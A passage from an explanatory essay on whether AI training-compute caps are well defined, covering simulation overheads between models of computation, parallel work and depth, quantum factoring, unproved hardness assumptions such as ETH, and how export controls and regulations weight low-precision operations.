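A one-tape program cannot improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof uses a method Hennie published in 1965. It uses only inputs that consist of a word w of m binary digits, then m zeros, then w reversed. For a given boundary between two squares in the middle section, the proof lists the machine's internal state each time the head crosses. This list contains all the information that passes between the two sides of the tape.

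Suppose two different words, w and v, produce the same list, each at some boundary in its middle section. If we join the left part of w's input to the right part of v's, the machine behaves on each side as it did before, so it accepts the combined input, which is not a palindrome. A correct machine must therefore produce different lists for different words.

There are 2^m words, but a machine with s internal states has fewer than s^k possible lists shorter than k. So for at least one word, the list at every boundary in the middle section has at least m / log₂ s entries. Each entry is a separate step and there are about m boundaries, so the machine takes at least about m² / log₂ s steps on that word's input. Since m is a third of the input length, the number of steps grows with the square of the length.

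We can conclude little about practical computers from this, because theorists generally consider a machine with a single work tape too weak to represent general-purpose computing. In 1993, Regan found the question wide open for stronger machines. Almost every two models seemed to define linear time differently, but few differences had been proved. One had been proved for the unit-cost RAM, which can add two long numbers in a single step. Nobody had proved that a RAM whose only arithmetic is adding or subtracting 1 could solve any yes-or-no problem in linear time that a multitape Turing machine could not.

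### A proof from axioms

*A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (Dershowitz and Falkovich, 2012) replaces the word "reasonable" with a set of axioms and uses them to prove the part of the thesis that concerns time. Three of the axioms come from Gurevich's definition of a sequential algorithm. First, the algorithm moves from state to state, and its current state determines the next one. Second, a state contains all the information the algorithm needs, and how the objects in it are represented makes no difference. Third, a fixed, finite list of expressions determines what happens in each step.

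These axioms alone are too generous. An algorithm could start with an infinite table of answers to an uncomputable problem, or treat a huge matrix multiplication as one step. Dershowitz and Falkovich therefore require that every operation available at the start can be programmed from a few basic ones: building an object out of existing ones (such as adding a digit to a number), testing whether two objects are equal, and looking up a stored value. They count only these basic operations. For a multiplication of two decimal numbers, they count the operations on individual digits, so a programmer can't lower the total by describing the algorithm in larger steps.

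The proof translates any such algorithm into a RAM program. As in the lambda calculus, the main obstacle is copying, and the remedy is similar. An algorithm that repeatedly replaces t with f(t, t) doubles the written length of t each time, so the RAM stores each distinct part once and uses pointers for the repeats. Each step then adds only a limited number of new entries. A run of T basic steps takes about T log T time on the RAM, which Cook and Reckhow's method then simulates on a multitape Turing machine. Dershowitz and Falkovich put the total overhead at "little more than cubic".

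For sequential machines, this replaces a vague dispute about what is reasonable with a question about specific axioms. The axioms apply only to deterministic algorithms that don't interact with anything outside while they run. They exclude random choices and quantum computation, and they allow parallel work only up to a limit fixed in advance. They also treat comparing two objects of any size as a single step, which Dershowitz and Falkovich admit may be unrealistic. Counting a comparison as more than one step would raise the algorithm's own step count, so the simulation's overhead would look smaller.

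### The space half

A cap on operations needs only the part of the thesis about time, while a cap on memory would also need the part about space. *Space is easier than time*, a 2013 post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, explains that among Turing machines alone, the exact type hardly matters for space, and one work tape of the required length is enough.

The RAM in the 2012 proof never reuses memory. Falkovich later fixed this by giving each stored object a counter that tracks how many pointers lead to it. When the counter reaches zero, the program can reuse the space. Memory use then stays within a constant factor of the original algorithm's, but only when measured in words, whose length grows with the logarithm of the memory in use.

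The same problem with pointers held up the lambda calculus. Forster, Kunze and Roth (2019), in *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space*, solved it for the version that evaluates arguments before substituting them and leaves the inside of a function alone until the function is applied. They measure time by the number of substitutions and space by the size of the largest expression. Their Turing machine combines two methods:

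- Carrying out each substitution in full keeps the space overhead constant, but can take exponential time if the expression explodes.
- Sharing repeated parts through pointers takes polynomial time, but n pointers need about log n bits each, which can exceed the space limit.

The machine starts with full substitution. If the expression becomes so large that the pointers would fit into the same space, it switches to pointers. The result covers computations that end in "true" or "false". A lambda computation whose expression keeps doubling uses far more space than time, which is impossible on a Turing machine because it takes at least one step to use each square. Forster and colleagues show that when the answer is only true or false, another lambda program can always compute it without this growth.

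Accattoli, Dal Lago and Vanoni (2022), in *Reasonable Space for the λ-Calculus, Logarithmically*, settled the space half for the pure lambda calculus, including computations whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input size. They measure the memory used by a particular evaluator, which discards unneeded data immediately and gives up one form of sharing. Without that sharing, the evaluator can be too slow to satisfy the time half, though they discuss how to recover both. Biernacka, Charatonik and Drab (2021), in *Strong Call by Value is Reasonable for Time*, extended the time result alone to strategies that evaluate arguments first and also simplify inside functions, as proof-checking software needs to do.

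### Parallel machines: work and depth

A parallel machine can break the polynomial bound if each round counts as one step. In the parallel RAM that Steven Fortune and James Wyllie described in 1978, every processor can create another one in a single round, so the number of processors can double each round and grow from one to about 1.5 × 10^26 after 87 rounds. Fortune and Wyllie showed that the problems such machines can solve in a polynomial number of rounds are exactly those a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class called PSPACE.

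Van Emde Boas put machines with this property into a "second machine class". The unit-cost RAM with multiplication also belongs there, because one instruction on a very long register does the work of many processors. If PSPACE is larger than P, as most theorists believe, no polynomial bound relates step counts in the two machine classes.

Even this class needs a limit on the number of processors. Falkovich describes Ian Parberry's example of a parallel RAM that starts with exponentially many processors and solves NP-complete problems, a large family of hard search problems, in constant time. Parberry responded that such a machine is not "reasonable". Falkovich replaces that judgement with a theorem about parallel algorithms that satisfy axioms like those for the sequential case and never have more than exponentially many processors. In polynomial time, these algorithms can solve the same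 problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial space.

The exception disappears if one counts operations instead of rounds. The total number of operations in a computation is called its work, and the number of parallel rounds is called its depth. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about 2 × 10^12 operations. With enough processors, the depth is only 15, because all the multiplications fit into one round and 14 more rounds add up the products in pairs. A single processor can do the same operations one at a time in about 2 × 10^12 steps, plus some bookkeeping. So if each operation is bounded in size, parallel hardware can finish much sooner, but it does not reduce the work below what a sequential machine would need for the same operations.

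A cap therefore has to limit work. If it limited depth, a developer with enough chips could train a model of almost any size. Doubling the number of examples in each training batch doubles the work of every update but adds only about one round to the depth, to add together the results from the two halves. A limit on the number of days or updates in a training run has the same weakness. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 in current laws are totals of operations, so they already measure work.

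### Quantum computers

Quantum computers remain an exception even when we count work. They store information in qubits, and describing the state of n qubits generally takes 2^n numbers. One gate acts on only one or two qubits, but it can change all of those numbers. The best-known result is Peter Shor's 1994 factoring algorithm, whose gate count grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits.

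The algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, choose a number such as 7 and take the remainders of its powers after division by 15. They are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4 and so on, with a period of four. Half the period gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of it are 48 and 50, and they share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. (Some choices of starting number fail, and the algorithm then tries another.)

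For a very large number, every known way of finding the period on an ordinary computer takes too long. A quantum computer prepares a state that combines a huge number of exponents and computes the remainders for all of them together. Measuring the state would give only one result, so the computer first applies a Fourier transform, which makes the possibilities that don't fit the period largely cancel out. The measurement then gives a number from which an ordinary computer can usually work out the period.

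To factor a 2,048-bit number, Shor's algorithm needs on the order of 10^10 gates, while cryptographers commonly estimate that the best classical methods need around 10^33 operations. A rule that counted one quantum gate as one operation would understate the classical equivalent of this computation by a factor of about 10^23.

Shor's algorithm challenges the weak thesis but does not refute it. An ordinary computer might be able to factor in polynomial time by some undiscovered method, or large quantum computers might be impossible to build, though most specialists doubt both. The quantum advantage also depends on the task. Shor's algorithm exploits a hidden period in the factoring problem, and nobody has demonstrated a comparable speed-up for training large neural networks. No single conversion factor would therefore suit every quantum computation, and a cap that covered quantum computers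 would need a separate rule for them.

### A cap on ordinary digital hardware

The chips that now train AI models are digital and finite, which makes their case much simpler. The most useful version of the thesis for them is Leonid Levin's, which Dershowitz and Falkovich quote. It says that a Turing machine can simulate t steps of a device with s bits in a number of steps equal to t times a fixed power of s. The s bits include all the memory and processors, so adding chips makes s larger, but the bound still holds.

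Dershowitz and Falkovich say that their proof does not establish Levin's version. Levin's version still holds for a clocked digital chip, because a Turing machine can simulate the chip tick by tick. At every tick, the chip's circuits compute the next value of each bit from the current values of other bits, and the Turing machine can work through those circuits one gate at a time. The simulation time per tick depends on the size of the hardware, while the number of ticks stays the same.

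For a cap that measures total work in bounded operations, this means that no new digital chip design can keep the count polynomial on a family of tasks for which other digital machines need exponentially many operations. A developer who appears to have found such a design has probably left some operations out of the count. Polynomial advantages remain possible and can be large in practice. With a quadratic overhead, 10^13 steps on one machine could correspond to 10^26 on another.

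## Is agreement up to a polynomial factor precise enough for a cap?

Agreement up to a polynomial factor is far too loose for most purposes. With quadratic overhead, a run of 10^26 steps on one machine could take anywhere from 10^13 to 10^52 steps on another. According to the notes in MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to do 10^22 operations. At that speed, they would do 10^13 operations in less than a millisecond. Hardware running at 10^20 operations per second, the limit in Aguirre's proposal, would take about 3 × 10^24 years to do 10^52.

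The limits people argue about are much closer together. The European and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which prohibit training above a specific number of operations: one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) guessed that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many companies, including France's Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the European Commission's guidelines require developers to estimate their training compute to within 30 per cent.

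At 10^26 steps, an overhead of T^1.04 already amounts to a factor of about ten, and T^1.005 exceeds the Commission's margin.

Theorists tolerate large errors because they often study tasks for which the number of steps grows exponentially. If a task of size n takes 2^n steps, 10^26 steps (about 2^86) are enough for n = 86, and squaring the number of steps only doubles n to 172. The computation needed to train a language model grows much more slowly with the model's size. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, it grows with the square of the number of parameters. 10^26 operations are then enough to train a model with about 900 billion parameters. The square root of that number, 10^13, is enough for about 290,000 parameters, and its square, 10^52, is enough for about 9 × 10^24.

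### Trying every key

A cipher such as AES scrambles a message with a secret key. In AES-128 the key has 128 bits, so someone who has a message and its scrambled form can try up to 2^128 keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, until one fits. A cap on floating-point operations alone would not limit this search. Suppose instead that a cap of 10^26 counts every operation, including the bitwise logic and table lookups that AES uses. Even at one operation per key, a developer who used all 10^26 operations on guesses would have less than one chance in three trillion of finding the key.

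With a quadratic error, the same budget could allow 10^52 steps, about 2^173, which is enough to try every 128-bit key trillions of times. Trying all 1.2 × 10^77 or so possible values of a 256-bit key is out of reach with or without the error. The table shows the results for other overheads, assuming every hidden constant is 1 and each key takes one step to try.

| Overhead | Most that 10^26 steps could be worth | Fewest steps that could be worth 10^26 | All 128-bit keys | All 256-bit keys |
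|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| T log T | 8.6 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| T² | 10^52 | 10^13 | Within reach | Out of reach |
| T³ | 10^78 | 4.6 × 10^8 | Within reach | Within reach |
| T⁴ | 10^104 | 3.2 × 10^6 | Within reach | Within reach |

The cubic case is close, because testing a real key takes several hundred operations, and counting them would put the 256-bit search just out of reach again.

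A cap still prevents a task if the computation the task needs exceeds the cap by more than the simulation overhead. Suppose a reference machine can reproduce T counted operations of any permitted device in at most f(T) steps. Then no permitted device can, under a cap of C operations, complete a task that needs more than f(C) steps on the reference machine, because the reference machine could simulate that device and finish within f(C) steps. If the cap is 2^86 operations, an overhead factor of a thousand raises this threshold to about 2^96 steps, while a quadratic overhead raises it to 2^172.

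The margin is very large for key search but small for a cap's main purpose, which is to prevent training runs above a certain size. A cap of 10^26 operations stops a run that needs 10^27 only if the overhead is less than tenfold.

### One budget has no asymptotics

The invariance thesis is even less precise than the table suggests, because the table sets the hidden constants to 1. With polynomial overhead, a computation that takes T steps on one machine can take up to a × T^k steps on another. The constants a and k depend on the pair of machines, and the thesis sets no limit on either. If a is 10^30, even a linear overhead (k = 1) turns 10^26 steps into 10^56.

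For a single finite budget, the bound rules nothing out. Only finitely many step counts lie at or below 10^26, so a large enough value of a covers any overhead in that range. The thesis restricts only how the overhead grows as T increases without limit, and a capped run never exceeds 10^26 steps.

For Turing machines, the constant factors can be arbitrary. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that if a multitape machine needs much more time than it takes to read its input, one can redesign it to run faster on long inputs by any constant factor. The new machine packs several of the old symbols into each square of tape, so it has more symbols and a longer list of rules. A cap of 10^26 "Turing machine steps" therefore means little unless it also specifies the symbols and rules.

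Complexity classes defined more finely than polynomial time also depend on the model of computation. Recognising palindromes, for instance, takes linear time on a Turing machine with two tapes and quadratic time on a machine with one. In *Beta Reduction is Invariant, Indeed (Long Version)*, Accattoli and Dal Lago (2018) call this dependence well known and conclude that it makes little sense to look for a linear relationship between models in general.

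Even where theorists agree on a model, their results can be irrelevant to a cap. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and for decades theorists conjectured that no method could have an exponent below 2. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, reports that Alman and Vassilevska Williams overturned the conjecture in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For n = 10^13, where n² is 10^26, the smaller exponent saves 2.4 per cent of the steps if the constant factors are equal. Counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two changes a total by far more, and complexity theory leaves that difference out.

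### What rests on unproved hardness

A cap that prevents someone from trying every key makes finding the key impossible only if no faster method fits within the cap. Nobody has proved that no such method exists for AES or any other practical cipher.

Cryptographers measure security in bits, where 128-bit security means that the best known attack takes about 2^128 operations. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos had found. One works against a version of AES-128 with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10, and Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, sees no threat to the full cipher. The other weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. It lowers the estimated security of HAWK-512 from the target of 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as little as 81. At 108 bits an attack would still take about 3 × 10^32 operations,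 far above a cap of 10^26. At 81 bits it would take about 2.4 × 10^24, well within the cap. Both cases use the same hardware and counting rule, so the difference comes entirely from the best known algorithm.

Ruling out unknown shortcuts would require a lower bound, a proof that every method takes at least a certain number of operations. A natural approach is to study Boolean circuits. Chukhin notes that a circuit of about T log T gates can reproduce T steps of a multitape Turing machine, so a task that needs a huge circuit also needs a long computation. But nobody has proved that any function in NP (roughly, the problems whose solutions are easy to check) needs a circuit that grows faster than in proportion to the input. Chukhin proves much stronger bounds for circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, but these don't help here because a capped developer can use circuits of any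 depth.

A counting argument that Claude Shannon published in 1949 gives an unconditional result for a specific circuit size. Describing a circuit of 10^26 gates takes fewer than 2 × 10^28 bits, since each gate needs only its type and its two inputs. A yes-or-no function of 100 bits has a table of about 1.3 × 10^30 answers, each of which can be chosen freely, so there are vastly more such functions than circuits of that size. Almost all of these functions therefore need more than 10^26 gates. But the argument does not identify any of them, let alone a useful one.

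Whether P equals NP is unknown. If they were equal, every search problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time would have a polynomial-time algorithm, though its constants might be enormous. A proof that they differ would not give a lower bound on the computation needed to break AES-128, because it would concern how running time grows with input size, and AES-128 has a fixed key length.

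### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026 many theorists relied on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z". Trying every assignment takes 2^n trials. Under ETH, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Under the strong form, SETH, c gets arbitrarily close to 1 as longer clauses are allowed.

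OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the exponent in OpenAI's running time as a constant times n log log n / √(log n) in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Because √(log n) eventually outgrows log log n by any factor, though very slowly, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) on 16 October without human input.

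Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods using an example with three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and so must switch 2 or switch 3. Five of the eight settings obey both rules, but because the rules share switch 2, one can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. The method introduces a dial, T, that gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule. The count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the rules share no switch, so the count is the product 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the slope of −2, the algorithm calculates the count at T = 0, which is 5. Larger problems need many dial positions and also rates of change, which take a lot of computation.

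The savings begin only at input sizes far too large to occur in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, OpenAI's algorithms amount to trying every assignment. Anthropic's algorithm does better, and Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improves it to beat the best older methods starting at about 2^420 clauses, if there are as many variables as clauses. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated crossover is at 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also proves, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the older methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

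A developer with 10^26 operations can read at most about 2^86 clauses, so these algorithms don't let a capped developer do any new task. Even a quadratic error in the cap would raise this limit only to about 2^173 clauses.

In October 2026, caps lost theoretical support for some exclusions. That support had always been weak at any particular size, because ETH doesn't specify c. If c were 0.001, 10^26 steps would have been enough for about 86,000 variables. Fortnow points out that the exclusions derived from ETH and SETH may still be true. He adds that OpenAI's algorithm doesn't improve on the roughly 2^n steps that the best algorithms take for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

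Some exclusions already have other support, including the lower bounds for attention, which matter for AI. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) points out that these bounds follow directly from a hypothesis about orthogonal vectors, which remains open. Under this hypothesis, given two collections of n lists of bits, it takes nearly n² steps to find a pair of lists, one from each collection, with no 1 in the same position. If the hypothesis is true, the attention bounds still hold despite the refutation of SETH, which their original proofs assumed.

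*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the more general Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. This is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. Many old results survive with slightly smaller exponents, including one about finding a round trip through all n points of a network with no crossing lines. For that task, ETH excluded running times whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis excludes exponents of n^0.49, n^0.45 or any other fixed power of n below 0.5. For 10,000 points, ignoring constants, √n gives 2^100 steps and n^0.49 gives 2^91, both above a cap of 10^26, but n^0.45 gives 2^63, well below it. The hypothesis excludes these smaller exponents only for sufficiently large n,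 so it doesn't determine whether the cap rules out the task at 10,000 points.

### How much real chips differ

The differences between real digital chips are much smaller than the polynomial worst cases. Unlike Turing machines, ordinary chips can jump to any memory address, and they use words of fixed length, so one chip can imitate another instruction by instruction. Multiplying two 64-bit integers on a chip that can only multiply 32-bit integers takes four multiplications and a few additions, whether the program runs for 10^13 steps or 10^26. Engineers can also run the same task on two chips and measure the difference.

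For a known chip, a rough calculation can put a ceiling on the computation behind each operation. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, its clock ticks a little under two billion times a second, and it can do about 10^15 FP16 operations per second. Simulating every transistor at every tick would therefore take about 150,000 transistor updates per operation, or half a million at 30 per cent utilisation. With another factor of ten for memory and the connections between chips, 10^26 operations would correspond to at most about 5 × 10^32 updates. Even with this deliberately wasteful simulation, that is more than half a million times too few to try every 128-bit key. A quadratic error would have allowed enough updates to try them all.

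The calculation holds only for the H100 and similar chips. Someone could build a chip that tests a whole key in what its maker calls one operation, so the unit has to limit the work in each operation. A cap that lasts for years would also need a ceiling for chips that don't exist yet.

Measured ratios also vary with the task. If a new chip gets three times as much done per counted operation on average, but thirty times as much on one kind of calculation, a developer who wants to get around the cap will design the training run around that calculation. A safe conversion therefore has to use the largest ratio that any task can achieve, but a benchmark measures only the tasks it includes. A fivefold error makes no difference to the search for a 128-bit key, but it could make a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, at about four times MIRI's limit, look permitted.

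## How should integer and low-precision operations be counted?

Counted operations differ largely in the width of the numbers they use. At its peak, an H100 does 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8, but the FP8 operations are less precise.

### What a chip does when it multiplies

Chips multiply by long multiplication in binary. To multiply 13 by 11 (1101 by 1011), a 4-bit multiplier multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, using one AND gate for each of the 4 × 4 = 16 one-bit products. It then shifts the four rows of products into position and adds them to get 143. An 8-bit multiplier has to form and add 64 one-bit products, a 16-bit multiplier 256 and a 32-bit multiplier 1,024, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the size of the circuit.

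Floating-point multiplication takes a few more steps. To multiply 6.5 (13 × 2^-1) by 2.5 (5 × 2^-1), the chip multiplies 13 by 5, adds the exponents and gets 65 × 2^-2, or 16.25. It then rounds the result to fit the format. The most common version of FP8 keeps four significant binary digits, so 65 rounds to 64 and the answer is 16.

Only the significant bits of a floating-point number go through the multiplier. FP32 has 24 of them, FP16 has 11, BF16 has 8, the common FP8 format has 4 and FP4 has 2. The number of one-bit products in a multiplication is the square of these counts, which gives 576, 121, 64, 16 and 4. FP16 needs nearly twice as many as BF16, although both use 16 bits. INT8 needs 64, four times as many as FP8.

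The additions don't shrink as quickly. A matrix multiplication sums thousands of products, and chips usually keep the running total in a wider format, such as FP32, to limit rounding errors. Adding floating-point numbers also requires extra circuitry to line up their exponents.

In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published a widely used table of the energy used by arithmetic operations on chips of the time. An 8-bit integer multiplication took about 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a 32-bit floating-point multiplication about 3.7, more than 18 times as much for four times the width. The absolute figures are long out of date, since an FP16 operation now takes roughly 0.15 picojoules, but energy use still rises steeply with width. For example, a more recent research chip does 3.5 trillion operations per joule in 8-bit floating point and 16.5 trillion in 4-bit integers.

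Yet halving the width only doubles the H100's speed. Its wires and registers carry a limited number of bits per clock cycle, so halving the width lets twice as many numbers through, however small the multipliers are. Designers also reuse circuits. According to *Rethinking Floating Point Overhead*, accelerators that handle several precisions typically perform wider operations on narrow arithmetic units, using either one unit several times or several units together. For example, a 16-bit integer multiplication can occupy four 8-bit units for one step or one unit for four steps.

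### Counting every operation equally

The simplest rule is in paragraph 125 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025): "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". The guidelines give no reason, but they drew on advice from experts working for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the centre, recommends the same rule and explains why. It argues that if two models each take 10^26 operations to train, the one trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than the one trained in FP16, so a threshold that stands in for capability should give both the same count. The study cites no experiment for the claim about performance, though later results are relevant to it.

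Equal counting also makes some estimates easy, since the formula 6 × parameters × tokens applies whatever formats the developer used. The developer can't lower the total by switching to a narrower format.

An estimate based on chip-hours is harder, because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an unnamed model that used 370,000 H100-hours. At half the FP16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23. If the developer had used FP8 for the same number of hours at the same utilisation, the total would have been 1.3 × 10^24. An estimator who assumes the wrong format will be off by far more than the permitted 30 per cent.

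Logs may not show which format the chips were using. Erben and colleagues point out that a chip's utilisation figure does not distinguish FP16 training from FP8 inference when both run on it at once. They recommend assuming the narrowest format in such cases, which may overstate the total but won't understate it.

### Weighting by bits

American export controls on chips count a wide operation as more than a narrow one. The measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as

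TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, previously used "bits × TOPS", where TOPS means trillions of operations per second. A commenter objected that the rule did not define an operation and that the industry had no consistent definition. Another pointed out that the rule's reference to bitwise operations could cover any data processing. The new formula covers only multiply-accumulates and counts each as two operations. The statutory AI thresholds do not specify how to count them.

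The technical notes settle several other questions:

- The bit length is that of the longer number going into the multiplication, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input counts as 16 bits.
- If a chip supports several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts.
- The speed is the highest that the manufacturer claims, even if no real program reaches it.

Integer and floating-point operations of the same bit length count the same. The main control level of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

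The best argument for weighting operations by bits is that an H100 then scores almost the same in FP16 (989 × 16 = 15,824) as in FP8 (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Someone who knows only how many H100s a developer used, and for how long, can therefore put an upper bound on the bit-weighted work without knowing the format. If all operations counted equally, they would have to assume FP8 throughout, which would double the estimate for a run in FP16.

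TPP measures a chip's rate of computation, so a cap on training would have to apply the same weights to a total number of operations. Export controls still use TPP. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 that also meet a limit on memory speed. The bureau's examples of such chips include Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100.

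### CTP and APP

The Bureau of Industry and Security had tried other weightings before TPP. For more than a decade, export controls on computers used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out the calculation and explains why governments abandoned it.

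CTP multiplied a processor's speed at each word length by

L = 1/3 + (word length in bits) / 96

A 64-bit operation counted as 1, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds, a 16-bit operation as a half and an 8-bit operation as about 0.42. The constant term of one-third gave even very narrow operations a substantial weight. CTP then took the highest result across all word lengths. For a machine with many processors, it discounted every processor after the fastest. The discount was 25 per cent if the processors shared memory. If they did not, it was 70 per cent or more for those beyond the 256th.

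By 2006, cheap processors had special instructions for sound and video that performed many short operations at once. Counting these operations overstated a computer's capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula was also hard to calculate and barely distinguished clusters of ordinary processors from the specialised supercomputers that mattered most for national security.

Officials considered counting processors, or including memory and network speed, but found that the alternatives raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. They settled on Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies a processor's speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 otherwise. The lower weight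 roughly reflected the smaller share of peak speed that other processors achieved on a range of applications. A machine capable of a trillion 64-bit operations per second scored 0.9 with vector processors, which was above the control level of 0.75, and 0.3 without them.

An 8-bit operation counted as 0.42 under CTP, then as nothing under APP, and now counts as 8 bits under TPP. The switch from CTP to APP in 2006 made sense because officials were worried about scientific and military simulations, which need 64-bit precision. APP would be useless for a cap on AI, since developers could do all their training in formats that it ignores.

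### Weighting by circuit size or energy

A rule could instead count each operation in proportion to the amount of circuitry it uses or the energy it takes. Neither measure depends on what a manufacturer calls an operation. Such a rule would distinguish INT8 from FP8, and it could cover a new format without anyone having to decide how many bits the format should count as having.

But the energy needed for the same multiplication falls with each generation of chips. A cap in joules would therefore allow more computation every year, while a fixed table of energies would soon be out of date. Arithmetic also uses only part of a chip's energy. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 0.7 picojoules for each FP16 operation at full speed, several times the 0.15 needed for the arithmetic. Much of the rest goes into moving data and running the clock. A count of one-bit products doesn't depend on how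 chips are manufactured, but it leaves out the additions and gives FP4 almost no weight.

The table below applies each rule to two runs of 10^26 operations each on H100s at full speed, one in FP16 and one in FP8. The figures for one-bit products cover only the multiplications, which make up half the operations.

| Measure | FP16 | FP8 | FP8 as a share of FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal count | 10^26 | 10^26 | 100% |
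| CTP's word-length factor | 5.0 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 83% |
| Operations × bits, as in TPP | 1.6 × 10^27 | 8.0 × 10^26 | 50% |
| One-bit products | 6.1 × 10^27 | 8.0 × 10^26 | 13% |
| Chip-hours | 28.1 million | 14.0 million | 50% |
| Electricity at 700 watts per chip | 19.7 GWh | 9.8 GWh | 50% |

Suppose the cap just allows the FP16 run. Under equal counting, the developer can switch to FP8 and finish in half the time, but can't do any more operations. Under bit weighting, the developer can do 2 × 10^26 operations in FP8, and counting one-bit products would permit about 7.6 × 10^26. Whether the extra allowance is a loophole depends on how much capability an FP8 operation adds.

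### What a low-precision operation buys

For FP8, the evidence supports Erben and colleagues. The Chinese company DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplication in training DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it developed R1. It first trained each of two smaller models in FP8 and again in BF16, then compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The FP8 losses stayed within 0.25 per cent of the BF16 losses.

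In work presented in 2025, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 465 small training runs at different precisions. In their formula, lowering precision has the same effect as removing some of the model's parameters. The effect is small at first but grows quickly as precision falls to a few bits. Assuming, as TPP does, that the compute used by an operation is proportional to its bit width, they found that about 7 or 8 bits gives the best model for a given amount of compute. A developer under a bit-weighted cap would therefore get a better model within the same limit by switching from FP16 to FP8.

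FP4 is a harder case. It can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, so groups of numbers share a scale factor that lets them cover a useful range. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. In MXFP4, every 32 numbers share a factor that must be a power of two.

In September 2025 Nvidia researchers reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4, with some sensitive layers in BF16. It scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 for a version trained in FP8. On that test, an FP4 operation contributed practically as much to the score as an FP8 operation, though the NVFP4 model scored slightly lower on coding.

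The losses are less reassuring. The FP4 loss was within 1 per cent of the FP8 loss for most of the run, but the gap reached about 1.5 per cent near the end. Loss falls very slowly as training continues, so even a small gap can represent a lot of training. According to the formula that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla experiments in 2022, a 12-billion-parameter model would have a loss about 1.5 per cent higher if it trained on about 4 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. By this measure, an FP4 operation contributed only about 40 per cent as much to training as an FP8 operation. The conversion is rough, because the formula comes from different data and models, and the test scores suggest a much smaller difference. By the same calculation, a gap of 0.25 per cent is equivalent to training on about a sixth fewer tokens, so the case for counting FP8 operations in full is much stronger than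 the case for FP4.

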